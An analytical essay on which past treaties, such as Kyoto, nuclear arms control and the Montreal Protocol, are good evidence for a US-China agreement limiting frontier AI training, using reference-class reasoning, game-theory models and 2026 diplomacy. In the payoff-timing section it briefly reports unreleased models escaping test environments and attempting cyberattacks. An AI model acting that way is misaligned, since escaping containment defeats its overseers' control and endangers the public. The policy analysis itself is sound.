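# Which past treaties are good evidence about whether countries can cooperate on AI

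## What a reference class is, and how a past treaty can be evidence

An international agreement to limit frontier AI would bind states to restrict how they build or use the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No such agreement is in force, so people argue about its prospects using precedents, which are past attempts at international agreement. They often cite the climate treaties, the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that thin the ozone layer.

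People draw opposite forecasts from past treaties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds the hope of a US-Chinese treaty on AI safety fanciful. He suggests that the climate treaties have gone poorly, and that climate was a far easier problem. His underlying reason, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more hopeful because of nuclear history. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he argues that rivals have contained nuclear threats before, and that a shared sense of danger may be enough to make them negotiate again. Center for Humane Technology's *From Ozone to AI*, a September 2025 newsletter about an interview with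 the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, presents the ozone story as proof that a technology's path is not fixed.

All of them address the same question, whether the states that matter would agree to limit frontier AI and stick to it. Some precedents are also cited by more than one camp. Greminger counts climate change among the threats that states with very different world views have found ways to tackle. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, treats Soviet arms control as a warning. It argues that Moscow cheated and that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to do the same. The disagreement is therefore about both which treaty AI resembles and what a treaty's history is evidence for.

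### Base rates and the outside view

The standard introduction to this kind of reasoning is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself. He was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making, and the members guessed that they needed about two more years. Seymour, the team's curriculum expert, made a similar guess, as Collins recounts in *The outside view*. Kahneman then asked him how similar teams had fared. Seymour said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. The team's textbook took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

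Kahneman retold the episode in McKinsey Quarterly and described Seymour's second answer as an estimate of the base rate in a reference class. A reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case, and the base rate is how often that outcome occurs within the class. Kahneman admitted that Seymour's survey, done from memory, was hardly scientific, but it still gave a better forecast than the team's detailed knowledge of its own plans.

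*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case at hand, and their plans and scenarios make the forecast more optimistic. The outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. Lovallo and Kahneman later broke it into steps, which Collins sets out for students. The forecaster picks a class, looks at the spread of outcomes in it, guesses where the new case falls, judges how reliable such guesses are, and moves the guess towards the class average, further if such guesses are less reliable. Suppose the average is 8.5 years, the team's guess is 2, and past guesses of this sort deserve a weight of only 0.2. The corrected forecast is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years.

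Planners have turned this into a routine. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and compares cost data from 70 years of transport projects. Tram lines are close to ideal for this method because they are much alike and planners have built many of them. Treaty forecasters have fewer past cases to draw on, and those cases are less alike.

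In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had once urged people to take the outside view far more often, complained that they were now using the phrase "outside view" for all sorts of reasoning, including extending a trend line, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and even distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only roughly a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. He objected that the good evidence for the outside view concerns reference-class statistics, so calling a hunch "the outside view" gives it credibility it hasn't earned. He wanted people to drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

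The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, the argument is an analogy, whatever its author calls it. Another participant thought this drew too sharp a line, since even grouping this year with the last ten is a judgement call. That seems right, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large here. "Climate diplomacy failed, so AI diplomacy will" rests on one case, or one family of related cases, which is too little to give a meaningful base rate.

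### The reference class problem

Even forecasters who insist on real statistics have to choose which ones to use. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An outcome can be common in one class and rare in another.

Take an invented town, and an experienced restaurant owner who is about to open a new place on Station Road. The town's records look like this:

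| Class | Opened | Still open after five years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All restaurants in the town | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Restaurants with an experienced owner | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Restaurants on Station Road | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Experienced owner and Station Road | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The new restaurant belongs in every row. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but his advice doesn't settle which row to use here. The bottom row fits best but contains only four restaurants, three of which survived. A standard 95% confidence interval for that survival rate runs from about 19% to 99%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. With the larger classes, the owner must choose between 70% and 30%, and the figures give no reason to prefer either rate or to average them. Those two rates are compatible with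 any number of survivors, from none to four, among the four restaurants that belong to both classes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the reference class problem affect the main rival accounts of probability as well as the account that defines it as a frequency. A forecaster who calls a number "just my degree of belief" still has to choose which record to use if the belief is supposed to be based on the record.

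*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make many predictions at once, as an insurer does. But these tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as an AI agreement. Such an agreement would be a treaty, a security bargain between rivals, a restriction on a profitable commercial technology, and an attempt to prevent a harm whose worst forms have not yet arrived. Each description picks out a different set of precedents, so someone who already knows which answer they want can usually find a description that supports it.

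### When a shared feature counts

A forecaster therefore needs a reason to think that a precedent resembles the AI case in the ways that matter. Philosophers have studied this as reasoning by analogy. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the basic form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is a past treaty, the target is an AI agreement, and the further feature is success or failure.

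An argument from analogy can't be graded by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences, because a real similarity may have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

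In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. And the target must not be known to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. For instance, physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. Hesse held that this analogy was no longer acceptable once they had discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

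Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no cause that connected those twelve properties to attraction by points, but his argument was still good. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. Bartha instead proposes two tests. Prior association requires a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the outcome. Potential for generalization requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

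A closer match can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though the match is poorer. Similarly, an AI agreement might face the same obstacle that a past treaty succeeded despite, and the treaty would then be weaker evidence than if the agreement didn't face that obstacle.

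*Governing the unprecedented*, a forum essay on climate lessons for AI safety, lists five problems that climate and AI share: scientific uncertainty, unevenly spread risk, free riders, misaligned incentives and political inertia. It also notes one difference, that climate change unfolds over generations while AI may compress decades of risk into a few training cycles. Bartha's tests require an account of which features produced the climate result, not just a count of similarities. If the cause was free riding among a great many states, an agreement that needs only a few states may avoid that problem, even if the other similarities hold. If the cause was instead the slowness of the harm, the one difference could matter more than all five similarities.

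Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a narrower comparison in Persuasion, and it is better because it is narrower. Miotti argues that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large industrial process that outsiders can trace, so states could monitor and enforce a ban. The argument states how the shared feature supports the conclusion, so critics can challenge that link. The conclusion also covers only whether states could monitor and enforce a ban. The size of the industry is little evidence about whether rival governments would want one.

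John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general test can tell good analogies from bad ones. He thinks the strength of each analogy depends on local facts about the two cases, which people have to find. One can accept much of this and still use Bartha's tests as a guide to which facts to look for. For treaties, these are facts about why states signed or refused, and why they later complied or didn't.

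Bartha also distinguishes between analogies that show a conclusion deserves to be taken seriously and those that support some degree of probability. Greminger's argument is mainly of the first kind, that nobody should rule out cooperation because states that distrusted each other have cooperated before. Aschenbrenner is talking about the odds of cooperation, which he considers slim, so both could be right.

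### Four features of an agreement

If shared features count only when they're connected to the outcome, it helps to decide in advance which features plausibly are. The theory of cooperation gives reasons to look at four: how many parties are necessary, whether compliance can be verified, when the payoffs come, and whether there are chokepoints.

A necessary party is a state or firm whose refusal would defeat the agreement's purpose. Many signatories are not necessary parties, so the number of signatures may be a poor measure of how hard the agreement was to reach. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues in *An easy coordination problem* that the list of necessary parties for AI may be short, and begins it with four company heads and the leader of China. A longer list makes agreement harder because any necessary party can block it. If each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance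 that all agree is 81% with two parties and 12% with twenty. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but adding necessary parties still makes agreement less likely. In a larger group, each member's restraint also does less to reduce the total harm, which makes it more tempting to leave the restraint to others.

Verifiability is how reliably, how quickly and at what cost to secrecy a party can tell whether others comply. It matters most between parties that distrust each other, and for that reason Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put verification at the centre of their draft treaty. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, shows why speed counts. Two states decide in every period whether to hold back or to race. Each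 gets R per period if both hold back and P if both race. A state that races while the other holds back gets T, which is the largest of the three. Once a state discovers cheating, it races for ever after. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value that a state puts on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now, and let k be the number of periods that cheating stays hidden. Then holding back is the better choice as long as

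δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and cheating stays hidden for six periods, the left-hand side is 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so a state does better to comply. If cheating stays hidden for seven periods, the left-hand side falls to about 0.48, and the state does better to cheat. The states' characters and intentions are the same in both cases, and only the time inspectors take to detect cheating differs.

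Payoff timing is when the losses from restraint, the gains from cheating and the avoided harm each arrive. The same inequality shows part of why this timing matters. If T rises from 5 to 41, the right-hand side becomes 0.95, and a country gains by cheating even if the cheating stays hidden for only one period. If a brief lead in AI brought a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner believes, the other side could not punish the cheating later, which would remove the model's only source of restraint.

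Whether countries cooperate can depend on when the harm becomes visible. In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that most global coordination problems get easier with time, because the damage eventually becomes visible enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, act65 expects the visible damage to come too late or not at all. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) also links cooperation to visible harm but is more hopeful. It argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, and that an AI crisis could create a narrow opening. The two differ on whether AI will cause a disaster bad enough to frighten governments, early enough to be useful, and small enough to recover from, and nobody knows the answer.

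A chokepoint is an essential input that so few actors make or control that they can restrict everyone else's access to it. The usual candidate for AI is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Scher and colleagues would verify their agreement largely by tracking those chips. A chokepoint can reduce the number of parties a treaty needs, because suppliers can hold back states that never consented, and it gives inspectors fewer places to watch. The four features therefore overlap. A precedent with a strong chokepoint will tend to score well on parties and verifiability too, so treating these as three separate advantages would count the same fact three times.

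### Signed, kept, effective

Saying that a treaty worked can mean three things. An agreement is signed when states conclude it, kept when the parties comply, and effective when the harm falls because of it. Much of the dispute over arms control comes from confusing these. Greminger's case is mostly about getting rivals to negotiate. NIPP doesn't dispute that, and even expects Beijing to be keen, but it objects that Americans would obey the rules and the Chinese Communist Party would not. Only a record of compliance could answer that objection, and evidence that Moscow signed agreements doesn't provide one.

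States can also comply perfectly with a treaty that achieves nothing, if they promised only what they already meant to do. And a treaty that some parties break may still slow the others down enough to do good. Effectiveness is the hardest level to establish because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the treaty, which no one can observe.

A forecast also depends on which of these levels it covers. Suppose, for illustration, that states sign half of the agreements they attempt, keep 70% of those they sign, and reduce the harm with half of those they keep. A researcher who studies signed treaties will report 70% compliance, but only 17.5% of the original attempts were signed, kept and effective. An AI agreement is still an attempt, so its reference class has to include the negotiations that collapsed, which are the cases most likely to be missing from a list of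 treaties.

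## The AI agreement being judged, and how it scores on the four features

A forecast about "an AI treaty" means little unless it specifies which treaty. The agreement considered here would include the United States and China, and would either limit large frontier training runs or require the parties to open them to monitoring. A training run is the process, often months long, in which a developer uses thousands of chips to produce a new model.

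Proposals that fit this description vary widely in strictness, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is near the strict end. It sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform during training. According to the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The rules cover any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

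An H100 working at a realistic 40% of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold, so exempting smaller clusters carries little danger. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the ban threshold in about seven hours. Leading developers train for months on clusters of that size or larger, so the draft would stop them from training anything close to today's best models.

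In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a looser agreement with the same kind of limit. The NATO states and China sign, but some states with much weaker AI industries stay out. AI keeps improving under the limit because developers still find better data and algorithms. No party can remotely switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is that a violator's reputation would suffer. Finke recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely go further.

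Finke also assumes that the agreement's signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He reasons that leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement to that effect, and that states willing to negotiate at all would probably share the fear. The assumption is reasonable for designing an agreement, but it doesn't help forecast whether governments will want one, because the people who signed the statement were mostly scientists and executives.

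Governments could also cooperate on AI without limiting it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China share their methods for testing AI systems, since future breakthroughs in safety may come from China as easily as from the United States. It adds that Chinese regulators already make companies register and test their models, so China has experience to offer. In the Yicai Global opinion piece *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Yue sees room for crisis communication, shared safety tests and common technical standards, but thinks it unrealistic to expect either country to stop competing in advanced chips or frontier models. Someone can therefore be hopeful about cooperation on AI but pessimistic about the target agreement.

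Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, proposes something between the two. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants the two governments to agree now on warning signs, and on which steps in development they would slow or pause if the signs appeared. This should be easier to sign than an immediate limit, because neither government has to give anything up at first. But they would later have to agree that a sign had appeared, perhaps just when one of them was about to pull ahead. Of Wagman's five examples, only an unusual jump in the use of computing power is easy to notice from outside. The others, such as AI systems doing more of the research on their successors, happen inside companies.

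### What the talks of 2026 produced

So far the United States and China have agreed only on the weaker aims. Shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, US officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about machines far beyond human ability.

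In the passages quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), the Chinese government described the result more loosely, saying that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent returned to the subject in November, describing the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, officials still had not told the public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

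Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI. Bessent described the most specific result the next day in a CNBC interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

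None of this limits a training run. Lonergan, writing before Shenzhen, pointed out that the dialogue and the channel restrain neither country's AI development and come with no verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and so reduce the risk of an accidental conflict. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported before the September summit that any agreement might be superficial but could be the start of something larger. The talks show that the two governments can discuss AI while competing over it. But a warning channel doesn't slow either country's progress, so their willingness to open one is weak evidence that they would give progress up.

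Worldwide rules look even less likely. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Trump told other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. His objection makes it doubtful that the United States would sign any worldwide agreement. It matters less for a deal between two countries, since he was making smaller agreements on AI with Xi at the same gathering.

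### Scores, and how firm they are

The table scores the target agreement, excluding the warning channel. "Firm" marks what informed people on different sides mostly accept, and "contested" marks what they dispute.

| Feature | Score | Firm | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary parties | Favourable | Two governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers | Whether China is necessary already, and how long other states stay unnecessary |
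| Verifiability | Mixed | Large data centres are hard to hide, and better algorithms are easy to hide | Whether inspectors could tell what existing chips are doing |
| Payoff timing | Unfavourable | Restraint has immediate commercial and military costs | When serious harm would come, and whether a lead would last |
| Chokepoints | Favourable for now | A few companies outside China dominate the making of advanced chips | How long that lasts, and whether export controls make a deal more likely |

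### Necessary parties

Most of the strongest models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with xAI and Meta also training very large ones. Katja Grace's list of people who need to agree covers the heads of all of these except Meta. In *An easy coordination problem*, published in April 2026, she asks what exactly would stop them. All four have said that AI is a huge risk to humanity, and they are rich, powerful and skilled at getting their way. If they decided together to pause, she doubts they would fail to persuade the other people they needed or to work out how to police the pause.

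Events since April have partly supported Grace, as three of the four she named have publicly moved in the direction she wanted. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) recount in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development in September. Only a few months earlier, a commentary in Fortune (2026) had criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for promoting the idea of an arms race with China.

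But company heads are a poor choice of necessary parties. If these four stopped, investors could replace them or fund their rivals, and none of them can force a competitor to stop. Only the American government can restrict every developer in the United States, and Grace doesn't mention the president. Her argument works better as a claim about governments, with the United States and China as the necessary parties. In the draft that MIRI summarises, the executive council would likewise consist at first of those two countries, deciding unanimously.

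An AI agreement may not need China. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Such estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, and American companies also have unreleased ones, so the true gap could be larger. The newsletter post *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model today, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down by itself.

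An agreement could work without China for a while. At its present speed, China would catch up with America in seven months if America stopped, or in 14 months if America continued at half speed. It would take longer if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, because their progress would slow too. Still, Carnegie stresses how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power, so it would be rash to rely on much more than a year. Any agreement meant to last longer than that would fail if China refused to join.

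Other states matter less at present, but one of them could quickly become necessary. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, allows 12 months for construction, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore suggests letting signatories leave on four months' notice, so that they could respond in time. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey had a notice period of four months or less.

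Open-weight models make it harder to count the countries an agreement needs. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can copy and modify it, and no treaty can recall the copies. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. Washington could try to organise a boycott, but Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* argues that other countries would be hard to persuade. They have recently learned that the American government can cut off access to American models with an export-control order, so they have reason to keep a Chinese alternative. With published models, many states could misuse AI that is somewhat below the frontier. But advancing the frontier still takes a great many chips, so far fewer states could do it, and an agreement on large training runs mainly needs those few.

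### Verifiability

Large-scale AI training requires big buildings, power lines, cooling and enormous orders of chips, and satellites, utilities and customs records can reveal much of this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes adding inspectors inside data centres and laboratories to examine the hardware and question employees. It argues that, with that access, an unapproved training run would be about as easy to hide as an aeroplane taking off in view of the control tower. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly agree that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development.

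These arguments are strongest for new data centres. A state that cheated by building one would need at least four months of visible construction before it gained anything, and the other side could use that time to respond. Existing data centres are a harder problem, because chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model, and the building looks the same from above either way.

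How closely existing chips must be monitored then depends heavily on how strict the limit is. If a company secretly diverted 100,000 H100s from its ordinary business, it would break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and an inspector who came once a month would probably miss it. The same chips would have to run for more than nine months to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A strict limit on the size of runs therefore needs something close to continuous monitoring, while a loose one leaves time for ordinary inspections but prevents less. Continuous monitoring would have to reveal what a company or an army is computing without giving away its secrets, and governments have often refused inspections because they feared exposing secrets.

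Algorithms are the part that inspectors can't see from outside. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads and a file of code. If such improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, then after four years a training run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes 81 times as much, or about 8 × 10^25. The parties could lower the limit every year, but the rules would then cover ever smaller clusters, and inspectors would have more places to watch. Scher and colleagues respond by restricting some kinds of research too, which is far harder to check than a building.

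Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and harmful enough to the cheater, that compliance is the sensible choice. This is the right standard, and it fits the earlier model of repeated cheating and punishment, in which a state complies if others would discover its cheating soon enough. People disagree about whether AI monitoring meets this standard, partly because nobody has yet run such a system between rival powers.

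### Payoff timing

Restraint would cause immediate losses for both countries. AI companies would give up sales, and governments would give up growth they hope for. The military losses could be greater. Lonergan says armed forces are attracted to AI for uses including intelligence collection, targeting, command and control and even routine office work, and notes that militaries have already used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

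The harm is less certain and could come suddenly. Goldstein and Salib describe several incidents in which unreleased models escaped the closed environments where companies were testing them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. The calls for a slowdown followed. This gives some support to Chatham House's hope that visible trouble can open the way to cooperation, and it counts against act65's fear that nothing visible will happen in time. But the incidents have frightened some executives more than heads of state, and governments responded by setting up a channel for communication rather than a limit.

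Supporters of an agreement also argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. That depends on the payoffs, and people who disagree about AI treaties often assume different ones.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each gets −1. A state therefore does better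 by building, whether its rival builds (−1 instead of −2) or not (1 instead of 0).

The Fortune commentary describes the contest over AI as a stag hunt, a game in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it fears the other will. AI might fit either description, because a country that races may lose control of what it builds.

Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. Let q be the chance that racing ends in a disaster that costs both countries 20. If there is no disaster, a country that races alone gains V and its rival loses V. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so these gains and losses average out to zero. If both hold back, each gets 4. In a single round, a country should then hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is holding back is at least

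(1 − q)V / (4 + 20q).

| Chance of disaster from racing | Decisive lead (V = 10) | Passing lead (V = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race in any case | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% |

In the top left cell the formula gives 190%, so even certainty that the rival will hold back isn't enough to justify restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The other three cells are stag hunts. With a 30% chance of disaster and a passing lead, a country should hold back even if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to race. At the same risk but with a decisive lead, it needs to be 70% sure that its rival will hold back. Wagman likewise writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

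This is why the main reply to Martin and Kelly is that a lead could be decisive. Aschenbrenner could accept every step of the reasoning and still expect a race, because he thinks V is very large. Their disagreement is then about the facts of how long a lead would last and how dangerous it is to race for one, and about what governments believe those facts to be.

In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The situation gets worse when the model includes "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, the option of striking first, or repeated rounds. By contrast, repetition makes cooperation possible in the simple model of cheating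 and punishment, so whether it favours a deal depends on the other assumptions.

Nobody knows whether AI could give one country a decisive lead. America's seven-month lead has not given it control over China, which is some evidence that such a lead is temporary. But it is weak evidence about the much more capable systems Aschenbrenner is talking about. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that a decisive shift in power may be technically impossible, but that believing in it could still be dangerous. If rivals thought American AI threatened their survival, they might take extreme steps to prevent it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use AI to threaten rivals' survival. A credible promise of this kind would make V in the table smaller for the country that fears losing.

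### Chokepoints

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs the largest share of those used for AI. This concentration makes it possible to slow AI development in a country that refuses to sign, but some of the suppliers' governments would have to cooperate. Finke's group of signatories includes the Netherlands, which belongs to NATO, but not Taiwan. Taiwan would be an awkward partner in any treaty that China signed, because Beijing claims it as part of China.

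The United States already restricts what China can buy, and it tightened its rules on AI chips again just before the Shenzhen summit, as BigGo Finance reported. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described chips and export controls as large disputes that the leaders left unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new restrictions will test the improved relations.

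Observers disagree about how well the restrictions work. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in the Fortune commentary, believes they have significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the whole approach an illusion. Smugglers have brought Nvidia chips into China despite the rules, and American prosecutors have charged several groups with doing so. Huawei and other Chinese companies also make their own AI chips, and Zhang describes a national push for domestic chips as American controls have tightened. If that push succeeds, the chokepoint will be gone.

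Washington uses its control over chips to stay ahead, while a treaty would use that control to hold everyone to a common limit. These uses conflict because each new restriction imposed to stay ahead gives China another reason to build its own supply, which leaves less control for enforcing a treaty. If an agreement took ten years to reach, that control might be much weaker than it is now.

Goldstein and Salib want to use the pressure while it exists. They expect China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The supply of advanced chips is the most obvious thing to throttle.

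The threat would have to be credible, and China can reply with threats of its own. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* reports that China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export, and that supply chains rerouted around American tariffs. Advanced chips are harder to reroute than ordinary goods because few factories can make them, but the smuggling cases show that it is possible.

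A threat also works only if the other side gains something by giving in. China would want to know that the pressure would stop if it signed, and that the agreement wouldn't just preserve America's lead. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, would make America's larger stock of chips less of an advantage, since it couldn't use them all for one huge run. That might make such a limit more appealing to China and less appealing to Washington.

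People also disagree about when a deal would be easiest to reach. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from nuclear history that serious talks about control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Until then it proposes a smaller step, a pause after any large jump in capability so that defenders can catch up, with China promising to do the same if it took the lead. A 2025 article in Lawfare likewise argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Goldstein and Salib's plan, by contrast, depends on an American advantage that parity would largely remove. If both views are right, Washington has the most leverage to seek an agreement while it is ahead, which is also when Beijing has the least reason to trust one.

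## Climate: Kyoto and Paris

People who doubt that countries can agree on AI most readily point to climate change, and their argument is serious. Governments agreed in 1992 that warming was a danger, and they have met almost every year since 1995 to deal with it. The science is well established, the damage is visible, and wind and solar power have become cheap, yet global emissions are still near their record high. They conclude that states which failed to restrain themselves over climate are very unlikely to do so over AI, where experts disagree about how large the danger is and the commercial rewards are arriving now.

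Aschenbrenner makes roughly this argument, and the blogger act65 also thinks AI is the harder problem, calling it "a permanent Prisoner's Dilemma". Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more hopeful about treaties but warns that, as with Kyoto, "the biggest contributors to AI risk may not sign". Chatham House considers cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present, citing great-power rivalry and weak institutions rather than the climate record.

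### What the treaties required, and who stayed

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set no targets but committed its members to regular meetings. The third meeting, in Kyoto in 1997, produced the first binding climate treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, the Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut emissions by an average of 5% below 1990 levels. The European Union had to cut 8%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Countries with targets had to meet them in the period from 2008 to 2012 and could trade emission allowances. China and India did not have to cut emissions.

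The exemption for developing countries kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. Months before the protocol was adopted, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound only rich countries. The Clinton administration never got the protocol ratified, and in March 2001 the Bush administration abandoned it as contrary to the country's economic interest. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

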